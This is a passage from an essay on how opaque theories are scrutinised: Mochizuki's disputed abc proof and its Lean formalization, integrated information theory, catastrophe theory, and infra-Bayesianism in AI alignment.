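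Mochizuki did explain the theory to people who came to him. Three colleagues, Go Yamashita, Mohamed Saïdi and Yuichiro Hoshi, worked through the papers in long discussions with him. But he declined to lecture abroad, and he took part in a December 2015 workshop in Oxford only by video link. Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist who attended, wrote afterwards that the talks on background material had been useful but that the audience got lost when speakers reached the four papers. Mochizuki attended a second workshop, in Kyoto in 2016, but that didn't produce an account that outsiders could follow either.

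In late 2017 several readers discussed the proof in the comments on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog. Peter Scholze, of the University of Bonn, wrote that he could not follow the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and Conrad reported that other people had separately told him they were stuck at the same place. Their agreement is better evidence of a gap than general confusion would be, because badly prepared readers would tend to give up in different places, each at the first definition they couldn't understand. It doesn't show that the corollary is false, or that nobody could fill the gap.

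Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was also hard to read, but it fared very differently. The conjecture says, roughly, that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched into a sphere. Perelman posted three papers in 2002 and 2003. They total about 70 pages and leave out many details. He lectured in the United States for a few weeks in spring 2003, answered questions and went home to St Petersburg. He never sent the papers to a journal.

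By the middle of 2006, three pairs of mathematicians had each written out the argument in several hundred pages or close to it: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, John Morgan and Gang Tian, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu. Their accounts were not completely independent, since Cao and Zhu later acknowledged that one of their arguments came from Kleiner and Lott's notes. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments in Perelman's papers, but they could fix all of them with his methods. The papers were difficult but not opaque, since trained readers could reconstruct the argument without him.

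Specialists could test Perelman's early results right away because he used Ricci flow, a technique that Richard Hamilton had been developing since 1982. Mochizuki's readers first had to learn hundreds of pages of definitions that few other people used, though they have also had much more time. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, counts five survey papers on the theory and says that mathematicians have verified it "countless times". None of those surveys has persuaded the readers who were stuck at Corollary 3.12.

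### Corollary 3.12

Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), the slides of a talk, gives a simplified picture of the argument. The picture has two copies of a number system, with each number in one copy matched to its Nth power in the other. If N is 2, then 2 matches 4, 3 matches 9 and 6 matches 36. This matching preserves products, since 4 × 9 = 36, but not sums, since 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 9 is 13 rather than 25. It also multiplies a number's logarithm, which number theorists call its height, by N.

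Mochizuki wants to describe both copies using only what they share, precisely enough to show that the matching changes the height by no more than a small error. If h and Nh differ by at most E, then h is at most E/(N − 1). For example, if N = 10 and E = 90, h is at most 10. In the real argument, h is the height of an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic curve) built from a, b and c, and E depends on the primes that divide them. A limit on h then gives roughly the limit on c that the abc conjecture requires.

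Scholze and Jakob Stix, a specialist in anabelian geometry at Frankfurt, spent most of a week in Kyoto in March 2018 discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze received a Fields Medal later that year. In a manuscript written after the visit, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, Scholze and Stix argued that the copies are identical apart from their labels, so a reader can treat them as one. But then h and Nh must be equal, which is impossible unless h is zero. Allowing a larger error removes the contradiction, but the error has to be at least (N − 1)h. In the example the inequality then becomes 9h ≤ 9h, which is true of every curve and so puts no limit on h.

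James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length and published a report on the dispute, offers a comparison in the comments on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* (2025), a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog. A programmer splits a line of code that has a syntax error, putting the left half on one computer and the right half on another so that no error message appears. In this comparison, Scholze and Stix ran the whole line on one computer.

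Mochizuki answers that Scholze and Stix oversimplified his argument. He argues that the shared data has to serve both copies at once, which makes sense only while the copies stay separate. The general idea is legitimate. For example, mathematicians can build a sphere from two flat sheets by matching each nonzero number t on one sheet to 1/t on the other. Treating the sheets as the same would imply that 2 = 1/2, but the construction is valid because they are kept separate. However, it never needs t and 1/t to be nearly the same size, whereas Mochizuki's argument has to compare h with Nh on a single scale at the end. Scholze and Stix think the factor of N returns at that step.

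Mochizuki also complains that they never proved, or even stated precisely, how their simplified version relates to his theory. They wrote only that they were confident restoring the details would make no difference. He adds that they have not published the manuscript in a journal and have refused his offers of further discussion. He is right that a contradiction in a simplified theory doesn't automatically carry over to the full one. But critics of a proof only have to identify a step that doesn't follow as written, even if it might be repairable, and the author then has to justify that step.

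He supports his complaint with the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce new theorems only when they believe they can provide full details promptly. But this rule applies to people who claim theorems, and in this dispute that is mainly Mochizuki.

Mochizuki's four papers appeared in 2021 in *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, his own institute's journal. He was its chief editor, but the journal said that he took no part in handling them. Scholze repeated the objection in a review for the database zbMATH. Outsiders can normally take publication as evidence that somebody independent has checked a proof. In this case it was weak evidence, because the referees were anonymous and did not publicly explain why they accepted the proof of Corollary 3.12.

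More contact with Mochizuki has not reliably produced agreement either. Boyd was in touch with him from autumn 2023 to autumn 2025 and became "very sympathetic" to the objection, though Mochizuki writes that Boyd could have resolved his doubts "smoothly and essentially painlessly" by talking to him in private. Scholze and Stix also left Kyoto unconvinced. Contact mattered just as much in Collins's study of laser builders, but those laboratories could test what they had learned by switching the laser on. People who leave Kyoto have no such test, whether they are convinced or doubtful.

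### A third version of the theory

Kirti Joshi, a mathematician at the University of Arizona, thinks both sides are wrong. In a May 2025 report, Joshi wrote that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete and that every assertion in the Scholze–Stix manuscript was false, and claimed to have filled the gap in the proof.

Joshi (2025) writes in *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* that the central difficulty is proving that the copies really differ, which Mochizuki's methods make very hard. Joshi therefore uses p-adic numbers to build copies that do differ. Two p-adic numbers are close together if a high power of a prime p divides their difference. Kiran Kedlaya and Michael Temkin showed in 2018 that these numbers have two extensions with exactly the same algebra but incompatible notions of closeness. Because the extensions differ in more than their labels, a reader can't merge them the way Scholze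 and Stix merged Mochizuki's copies.

This is a sensible reply to the claim that only labels distinguish the copies, but it doesn't prove the inequality by itself. Neither camp accepts that Joshi has proved abc. Mochizuki dismissed the work in 2024 and has since compared it to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot. Joshi replies that Mochizuki had not read the part that deals with all primes together. Scholze also rejects the proof, and every expert Woit asked was pessimistic about it. Woit hopes that a journal's referees will either vouch for the papers or show where they fail.

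Joshi has also written what he calls a "Rosetta Stone" for translating between his theory and Mochizuki's. Dyson did something similar for Feynman's diagrams, but physicists could check his translation by calculating the same number by both methods. Joshi and Mochizuki, the two people best placed to compare their theories, disagree about whether the translation is correct, and no calculation could show which of them is right.

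### Turning to Lean

Timothy Chow, a mathematician commenting on Woit's post, pointed out that if the proof of abc is correct, anyone who understands it and is proficient in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, can formalize it, which would end the main controversy. But failure to formalize it would not refute Mochizuki, who could blame the people doing the work or the limits of Lean. Only a formal *disproof* of abc would rule out his proof, and nobody expects one. Chow also saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side thought formalizing the proof was worth doing.

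In the October 2025 report, Mochizuki calls formalization an important goal, and by April 2026 he was giving a progress report on joint work with Hoshi, Yamashita and others. He thinks the logic of the theory is simple and doesn't really need verification, although he welcomes it. Lean appeals to him mainly as a way to communicate. By his account, when he tells mathematicians that the logic is elementary, they feel insulted or refuse to believe that abc could follow from anything so simple. He says they won't study the papers without some confidence that the theory is right, but can't judge it without studying them. A formal record of the logic, which nobody could misread, might break this cycle.

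The plan has five stages:

1. Derive Corollary 3.12 from the theorem before it, Theorem 3.11.
2. Prove Theorem 3.11, taking the first two papers as given.
3. Prove what is in those two papers, taking earlier work as given.
4. Formalize that earlier work, which dates from 1995 to 2015.
5. Add the numerical estimates.

In April the project was early in stage 1. It had "skeletal" code, not yet released, for the final part of that stage. The code starts from an intermediate statement labelled 3.11.5, which isn't in the published papers, and ends at Corollary 3.12. According to the abstract in AITPM's *Workshop on AI and Theorem Provers in Mathematics* (2026), his group can't produce large amounts of professional Lean code, so the skeleton is meant to explain the logic to people who can.

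Code of this kind can confirm that 3.12 follows from 3.11.5 without confirming 3.11.5 itself. If the disputed comparison of h with Nh is now among the assumptions, Lean will accept the code and the critics will object to that assumption instead. Mochizuki partly anticipates this when he writes that stage 1, properly understood, just shows that stage 2 is what matters. Releasing the code would still be useful because it would commit him to an exact list of what Theorem 3.11 has to provide, and Scholze and Stix could then say which item they reject.

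A second project, Project LANA, may be better placed to find out. It aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to verify Mochizuki's theory. ZEN Mathematics Center (2026), part of a Japanese university, announced it on 31 March with researchers from Utrecht and the University of Alberta, and New Scientist reported on it in April. The project's leader, Fumiharu Kato, has written a popular book about the theory. In 2025 he and Hoshi organized a conference, *Anabelian Geometry and its Computer Formalization* (ZEN Mathematics Center, 2025), with Johan Commelin of Utrecht, Adam Topaz of Alberta and Kedlaya. Commelin and Topaz had earlier led the formalization of a difficult theorem by Scholze and Dustin Clausen, so they have worked with people on both sides of the dispute.

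LANA presented an interim report on 17 July 2026 covering the project's evaluation of the theory, the remaining issues and the relationship to the Scholze–Stix manuscript, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). The verification was therefore still unfinished.

### The announcement of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the abc conjecture that he and an unnamed colleague had found with heavy use of the company's model Claude. The announcement also listed several other famous problems in number theory. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that the key was finding "the right definition". He did not present the work as a completion of Mochizuki's.

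Alpöge released the statements of the theorems first, in 41 Lean files, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's report, 鹭羽 (2026), *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界*. The version of abc in the files is stronger than the conjecture because it includes an explicit formula for how large the exceptions can be. The files have the word "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of each proof. As of 8 December Alpöge had not released the proofs, though he said they would be out soon. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, pointed out that only the statements were available and said he expected proofs shortly.

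Alpöge's record is a good reason to expect them. In November he proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement of its "full confidence" in the proof. Still, a record is what Sperber calls an external reason, and nobody outside can check the abc proof until it appears. The code of practice that Mochizuki likes to cite is also relevant, because other number theorists now have to decide whether to keep working on the same problems, though a delay of a few weeks would do them little harm.

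The abc proof could remain hard to understand even after the dispute about its correctness is settled. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis still had no complete explanation for human readers a few days after the Lean community accepted it. Mathematicians could be sure of the theorem without understanding why it is true. If the abc proof is also accepted in Lean without a complete explanation, they will know that the conjecture holds but may still have to wait for somebody to explain the new definition.

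A new proof of abc, checked in Lean, would settle whether abc is true but not whether Mochizuki proved it. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a wrong method. Mochizuki's supporters could treat the new result as a second proof of a theorem they have had for years, and his critics could treat it as the first, without either side contradicting anything checked in Lean.

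The new proof would make it harder to check Mochizuki's argument by computer. Chow argued that a formal proof of abc by someone following Mochizuki would make the finer points of the theory irrelevant. But once Lean's libraries contain a different proof of abc, a formalizer could use it to derive the final results of Mochizuki's papers, and Lean would accept them whether or not his own argument works. Anyone who wants to test the theory would have to rule out such shortcuts and formalize the intermediate steps, especially Theorem 3.11 and the step from it to Corollary 3.12.

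Fewer people would have a reason to try, because many readers took up the theory to find out whether abc was true, and they could now do that without learning about Hodge theaters. Those who remain would mostly be interested in the anabelian geometry. In the comments on Woit's blog, Boyd reports that Mochizuki has said he is not particularly interested in abc. Boyd also reports that some specialists who don't care about the conjecture are already studying the geometric techniques in Mochizuki's papers, and he hopes they can separate those techniques from the disputed argument.

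## How integrated information theory and catastrophe theory were challenged

Critics of integrated information theory have had to challenge it without a proof checker, since none can settle what consciousness is. In 2014 a computer scientist published a counterexample. In 2023 a group of 124 scholars publicly called the theory pseudoscience, and in 2025 a consortium published an experiment that the theory's own proponents had helped to plan. The experiment changed what some researchers did next, while the counterexample and the declaration mostly made each side more confident in its position. Catastrophe theory, a mathematical account of sudden change that was fashionable in the 1970s, fared worse, and most social scientists gave it up within a few years of a detailed attack in print.

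### What phi measures

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, starts from features of experience that he considers self-evident, such as its unity, and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, illustrate unity with the word HONEYMOON. Seeing it is not the same as seeing HONEY on the left plus MOON on the right. Phi (Φ) is meant to measure how far a system is more than its parts. To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the system in two that least changes how its elements affect one another. Phi is the size of that change. According to integrated information theory, a system with more phi is more conscious, and a system with none has no experience as a whole.

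For example, four switches might each copy the state of one other switch at every tick of a clock. If they copy each other in two separate pairs, a cut between the pairs breaks no connections, so phi is zero. If they form a ring, every cut breaks at least two connections, and phi is 2 bits in a simplified version of the measure. A ring of a thousand switches also has a phi of 2 bits, because cutting it into two arcs still breaks only two connections.

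### Aaronson's counterexample and Tononi's grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looked for simple systems that can't be cut in two without losing a lot of information. His first example multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed table of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix. This amounts to calculating a polynomial's value at n points, and the error-correcting codes on DVDs use the same arithmetic. Every group of outputs depends as much as possible on every group of inputs, so any cut destroys a lot of information.

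With a small change to the matrix, phi is half of all the information the system can hold. If n were about 10¹⁴, a size Aaronson thought existing computers could handle, phi would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Networks of simple logic gates can have nearly as high a phi, even with only three wires per gate, if the wires spread out enough that each group of gates connects to a larger group (an expander graph).

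The definition of phi had a gap. In the original matrix, every cut ties for the minimum, and Aaronson found no rule for choosing between them, although the choice strongly affects the final value of phi. He got a definite answer with a small change, using only half of the matrix's rows, each twice, which makes the system *less* integrated. He also reports that he struggled to find a complete definition of phi in a large literature with several competing versions. Readers of the free energy principle had similar trouble with missing steps and changing definitions.

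Tononi replied within days, in a 14-page essay. In his answer, *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson credits Tononi with restating the argument clearly and accepting its conclusion that a large enough expander network of XOR gates (gates that detect whether their inputs differ) would be conscious. Tononi added that the network need not be an expander, since a flat square grid of the same gates would also be conscious. A cut down the middle of a grid of n gates crosses about √n connections, so a grid of a million gates scores on the order of a thousand, and the score increases without limit as the grid grows. A single line of gates, like the ring, never scores above a small constant.

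Tononi argued that common sense is a poor test of a theory, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that if a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, people would conclude that it didn't measure temperature, because boiling water and ice are part of what they mean by hot and cold. Nobody has a separate instrument for detecting consciousness, so he thought a theory of it could only be checked against clear cases, such as awake people, who are conscious, and DVD players, which aren't.

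They also disagreed about the cerebellum, which has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. People who lose most of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech but don't report being less conscious. Tononi counts this as evidence for the theory, because the cerebellum's wiring looks poorly integrated. Aaronson answered that if intuition can't rule out a conscious grid, it can't rule out a cerebellum with a separate consciousness. Patients' reports are better evidence than intuition, but only about consciousness that patients can report. The theory's success with the cerebellum is therefore little reason to trust it about grids, which can't report anything.

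Tononi and Aaronson agreed on the essentials of the calculation but not on whether its result was absurd. The counterexample therefore didn't end the discussion the way a valid one normally does in mathematics, where both sides already agree on what it contradicts. Aaronson's view hadn't changed five years later, when he gave a talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), on lessons from the theory's "failure". The exchange was still useful to others because it put on record a consequence of the theory that readers could judge without following the mathematics. Aaronson also wrote that being definite enough to refute put the theory in something like the top 2% of mathematical theories of consciousness.

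The measure of integrated information has kept changing. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) describes a 2026 refinement under which a system whose next state is certain scores zero. A grid of perfectly reliable XOR gates would then no longer count as conscious. But real gates occasionally fail, and Tanabe calculates positive scores for noisy rings, so the refinement doesn't obviously rule out consciousness in a physical grid. A reader who learned the theory from the 2014 exchange would have to redo the argument with the new formula.

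### The Cogitate experiment

Nobody can yet calculate phi for a human brain, so experimenters have instead tested what proponents of integrated information theory say about brains. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) compared the theory with a rival, global neuronal workspace theory, which is associated with the Paris neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. In workspace theory, people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, playing a central part.

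The team, called the Cogitate Consortium, ran an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of both theories and neutral researchers agreed beforehand on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Only the neutral teams collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*, in February, four months before the consortium announced its first results.

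The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for a few targets. Of the participants, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 had their brains' magnetic fields recorded, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Every picture was easy to see, so the theorists could not attribute a missing brain signal to a faint stimulus.

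| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Face or object: both areas. Direction a face was turned: reliably only at the back |
| For how long? | As long as the person sees it | Bursts of prefrontal activity when the picture appears and disappears | Sustained at the back for face or object, but not for direction; prefrontal burst only at the start |
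| Which areas synchronize? | Visual areas at the back, throughout | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | No sustained synchrony at the back; a brief prefrontal link on a second, exploratory measure |

Workspace theory's clearest failure was that the burst it predicted at the end was missing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, although the same analysis found it in ten electrodes elsewhere. Integrated information theory's clearest failure was the missing synchrony, because the theory says that a network's connections help determine what someone experiences. The second result is less certain because very few electrodes were in the early visual areas. One connectivity analysis had 12 electrodes there and 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

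Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the mathematical core of either theory, and that theorists could keep the core and change their claims about the brain. According to Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, proponents of integrated information theory link phi to the back of the cortex because they expect the lattice-like connections of the sensory areas there to produce high integration. Tononi gave a similar reason for thinking that a grid is conscious, so the prediction about the cortex has the same source as the consequence that Aaronson found absurd.

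The new protocol describes a follow-up in macaques and mice, using electrodes that record individual neurons. The experimenters will also interfere with prefrontal activity, using electrical stimulation in the macaques and light in the mice. If workspace theory is right, this should change the information about the stimulus that they can read from areas further back, whereas that information should survive if integrated information theory is right. For integrated information theory to pass, the experimenters must also find sustained synchrony, so its proponents have accepted a second test of the prediction that failed in people.

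Workspace theory's predictions have changed more. In Cogitate, it predicted silent storage while the picture stayed up and a burst when it disappeared. In the new protocol, it predicts active, sustained maintenance, and the burst at the end is "not a direct prediction" because it requires the subject to notice that the picture has gone. Dehaene didn't co-write the new protocol, so the difference may come from a different proponent representing the theory. Both sets of predictions are in print, so anyone can see the change. With the free energy principle, readers have had to piece together such changes from papers that rarely announce them.

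The experiment therefore changed how people test these theories more than what they believe about them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the results are stronger evidence of weak measurements than of weak theories. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a rival theory, told the *New York Times* that he didn't get the impression the results had "done anything to the theories" (Zimmer, 2025).

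### The open letter

Lau was one of the reviewers of the paper the consortium submitted to *Nature*. In July 2023 he objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He posted his review online in August and then helped to write an open letter. Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reports that 124 scholars signed the letter, which appeared on 15 September. The signatories included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux.

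The signatories were reacting to press coverage of the first results, which had presented integrated information theory as a leading theory that had just been seriously tested. They replied that the experiment hadn't tested the theory's central claims, that those claims imply some consciousness even in plants, and that the theory deserved the label "pseudoscience". Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) explains that they worried about how clinical and ethical decisions would be affected if people took the theory seriously.

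Some of the theory's critics disliked the letter. In a post quoted by ScienceAlert, the philosopher David Chalmers, who co-wrote the Cogitate paper, agreed that the theory has many problems but compared the accusation to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". He and others feared outsiders would conclude that the whole study of consciousness was bogus.

The signatories were right that the experiment did not test phi, and the consortium later said much the same in its paper. But the number of signatures adds little to that argument, because a reader can't tell how many of the 124 had worked through the mathematics and how many relied on Aaronson or on one another. The same problem arises when a theory has many admirers. The charge of pseudoscience is also hard to check, because philosophers don't agree on a definition. A theory with an untestable core can still lead its proponents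 to make predictions that fail, as integrated information theory did.

In March 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* published a longer commentary by the signatories, together with a reply. In the reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues wrote that the letter had "much fervor and little fact" and that attempts to call the theory pseudoscientific "expose a crisis" in the dominant approach, which explains consciousness by what a system computes. The dispute had begun over one theory, but each side now thought the other's whole approach was in trouble. In the same journal, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* and tried to draw useful lessons from the clash. Critics who had signed the letter stood by it when the Cogitate paper came out in April.

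### Catastrophe theory and the angry dog

René Thom, a French mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1958, wanted to explain how gradual causes can produce sudden changes, such as the folding of an embryo. His book *Stabilité structurelle et morphogenèse* (1972) combined mathematics, biology and philosophy, and many readers found it very hard. Its main theorem is about systems that settle at the low points of a smooth landscape. If at most four adjustable quantities control the landscape's shape, low points typically appear and vanish in only seven basic ways, which Thom called elementary catastrophes.

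Most people outside mathematics learned the theory from Christopher Zeeman of the University of Warwick, who was a far clearer writer. His favourite model was the cusp, which has two controls, a and b. The system's state x settles where

x³ − bx − a = 0

The control a pushes the state x up or down. If b is zero or negative, x follows a smoothly. If b is positive, the equation has three solutions when 27a² is less than 4b³. The middle one is unstable and the outer two are stable, so the state depends on where the system was before.

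In *Scientific American* in 1976, Zeeman applied this to a dog that is both angry and afraid. Here x runs from flight (negative) to attack (positive), a is how far rage exceeds fear, and b is how strong the two are together. With b = 3 for an agitated dog and b = 0 for a calm one, the equation gives:

| Rage minus fear (a) | Calm dog | Agitated dog, rage growing | Agitated dog, fear growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
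| −3 | −1.44 | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.88 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.53 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The third column follows a frightened dog as it slowly gets angrier. The dog keeps cowering even after its rage exceeds its fear. When a reaches 2, the value in the column jumps from −1 to 2 and the dog attacks. A dog that starts out attacking continues until a falls to −2, then suddenly flees.

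The model is easy to grasp and matches many people's experience of dogs. Zeeman and others applied similar models to heartbeats, nerve impulses, prison riots, anorexia and stock market crashes. An English translation of Thom's book appeared in 1975, and early the next year *Newsweek* compared the theory's importance to that of calculus.

### The attack of 1977 and 1978

In October 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann, mathematicians at Rutgers University, published a critique of applied catastrophe theory in *Nature*. They followed it in 1978 with a paper of about 100 pages in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. They examined the theory's applications in biology and the social sciences one at a time and argued that Thom's theorem, which they did not dispute, gave those applications almost no support.

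The dog example shows why, because the theorem applies only if a dog's behaviour settles at the low points of some smooth landscape, and nobody had shown that it does. Even then, the theorem doesn't establish that rage and fear are the right controls, or that a cusp lies anywhere near the values real dogs reach. It holds only up to smooth stretching and bending of the axes, so the modeller has to choose numbers like those in the table. It also doesn't determine when the jump happens. In Zeeman's model, the dog's behaviour stays at its low point until that point vanishes, at a = 2, but a modeller could equally assume that it jumps as soon as the other low point is deeper, at a = 0. Zahler and Sussmann also complained that many of the models put numbers on things like aggression without a sound way of measuring them.

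Zeeman and other defenders replied in *Nature* that December, but applications in the social sciences soon became rare. Thom later described the theory as sociologically a shipwreck, though a subtle one because many of its ideas had spread. The critique was probably one of several causes of the decline. Journalists had promised far too much, and chaos theory was starting to attract people with the same interests.

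Still, the attack had advantages over the challenges to integrated information theory. A sociologist who used the cusp could look up the objection to a particular model and check it, whereas the word "pseudoscience" gave readers nothing to check. Tononi had answered Aaronson by accepting an odd consequence of his theory, but Zeeman couldn't respond that way because the complaint was that the theorem didn't support the models. And most social scientists who used the cusp had borrowed it, so they could stop using it without giving up a research programme.

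Vladimir Arnold and others continued the mathematical work, extending Thom's classification as part of singularity theory, which is still an active field. Physicists such as Michael Berry and John Nye used it to explain caustics, the bright curves that form where a curved surface focuses light, like the pointed one at the bottom of a coffee cup. Engineers used it to analyze the buckling of beams and shells. In these cases the laws of optics or mechanics determine the landscape and the controls can be measured, so the theorem does apply.

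### Whether economists discarded too much

In 2007 the economist J. Barkley Rosser Jr. granted that many applications of catastrophe theory in economics had been poor, but thought that economists had overreacted by avoiding the theory altogether. The main example was Zeeman's 1974 model of stock exchanges, in which some traders buy and sell according to what they think a company is worth and others, called chartists, follow the trend. The market adjusts smoothly when there are few chartists but can crash when there are many.

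Economists had objected that the chartists weren't rational, when most leading models assumed that everyone was. From the 1990s many economists built models with these two kinds of trader, usually without catastrophe theory. This supports Rosser's point about Zeeman's economics more than it supports the cusp.

Statistical work provides better evidence for the cusp. Around 1980 Loren Cobb developed a way to fit the cusp to noisy data, so it could be compared with simpler models, and some psychologists have used such methods to study children's development. In 2009 Jozef Baruník and Miloslav Vošvrda fitted a cusp to US stock market data, using trading volume to represent the fundamental traders and a ratio of options trades to represent the chartists. The cusp described the crash of October 1987 better than the alternative models did, but the alternatives better described the fall in September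 2001, which had an obvious cause outside the market.

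## Hard-to-read frameworks in AI alignment

Economists could test the cusp on market data, but alignment theorists often have no comparable data, because many of their questions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet. They use mathematics and philosophy to work out what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals, and how to keep a system doing what people intend when it is more capable than they are. Few people work on such questions full time, and most of them know one framework much better than the others. Much of the work appears on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum instead of in journals, so no referee makes authors define their terms or finish their proofs, and an idea can gain followers long before anyone has checked it.

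### Infra-Bayesianism

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. The standard guarantees assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. This assumption fails for an AI system in the real world. The world contains the system itself and others at least as complicated, and no hypothesis that fits inside the system could describe them all exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed a remedy in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

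In their framework a hypothesis can leave things open. It specifies a set of probability distributions without saying how likely each one is, and the agent prepares for the worst of them. In the simplest version, the value of an action x under a hypothesis h is

v(x) = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in h(x)

and the agent picks the action with the highest v.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind and tested it on two slot machines (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The first machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Something unknown, possibly an opponent, chooses the exact probabilities each round. The second machine has the better worst case, 0.4 rather than 0.3, so the agent always plays it. It would do so even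 after a long run of better results from the first, because past rounds don't help predict the next one.

So far this is close to imprecise probability, a theory that philosophers and statisticians have studied for decades. Learning from observations is harder, because an agent that always plans for the worst can abandon a good plan halfway through. To prevent this, Kosoy and Appel give each distribution a weight λ and a constant b, so that a plan with return f is worth λE[f] + b. When an observation rules out some futures, the update adds their value to b instead of discarding it. Suppose a plan earns f if a fair coin lands heads and 0.6 if it lands tails. After heads, the plan is worth 0.5f + 0.3 (before a final rescaling), the same as before the toss.

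The original posts develop this in very general terms, and few readers got through them. In early 2023 David Matolcsi, who had spent three and a half months studying the theory with Kosoy as his mentor, reported Kosoy's estimate that three people in the world fully understood them. Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research in a newsletter, could write about the posts only after hearing Kosoy explain them on a podcast. LessWrong's index page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists at least eight explanations by other people between 2021 and 2025, as well as a bounty for another. Kosoy and Appel now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's 2025 series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of their own introduction, because the introduction's notation is obsolete. Gelb's series mostly uses plain sets of distributions and leaves the weights and constants to the last part.

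In a mostly critical review, Matolcsi credited the framework with real progress on learning when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, but found few finished results. Matolcsi also doubted that powerful AI systems would resemble ideal agents closely enough for the theory to help. The sharpest objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension that Kosoy discusses in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Agents in this extension care about which computations the universe runs, but under its mathematics no computation could have negative value, so an agent would accept eons of torture for other people in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy agreed that this was a serious problem. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025) gives new definitions that remove the restriction.

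The experiments by Aryal and colleagues also show what caution costs. In one of them, the better of two machines is sometimes a trap that occasionally costs 1,000 points. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with somebody who knows the true situation:

| Share of worlds with a trap | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
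| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When traps are common, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right expectations and far better than one with the wrong expectations. When traps are rare, the figures imply that it plays the worse machine in about 99 rounds out of 100. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common traps are, which the agent does not estimate.

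The theoretical work has moved towards ordinary learning theory. In the master's thesis *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proved limits on regret for a class of these problems. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) then found a special case that a computer can handle efficiently. Total regret there grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long roughly halves the average loss per round. They also proved that several slight generalizations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for them almost certainly doesn't exist. A learning theorist can check this work without reading the 2020 posts. The result is still a long way from any real AI system, and Kosoy and Pathak call it a small step.

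### Natural abstractions

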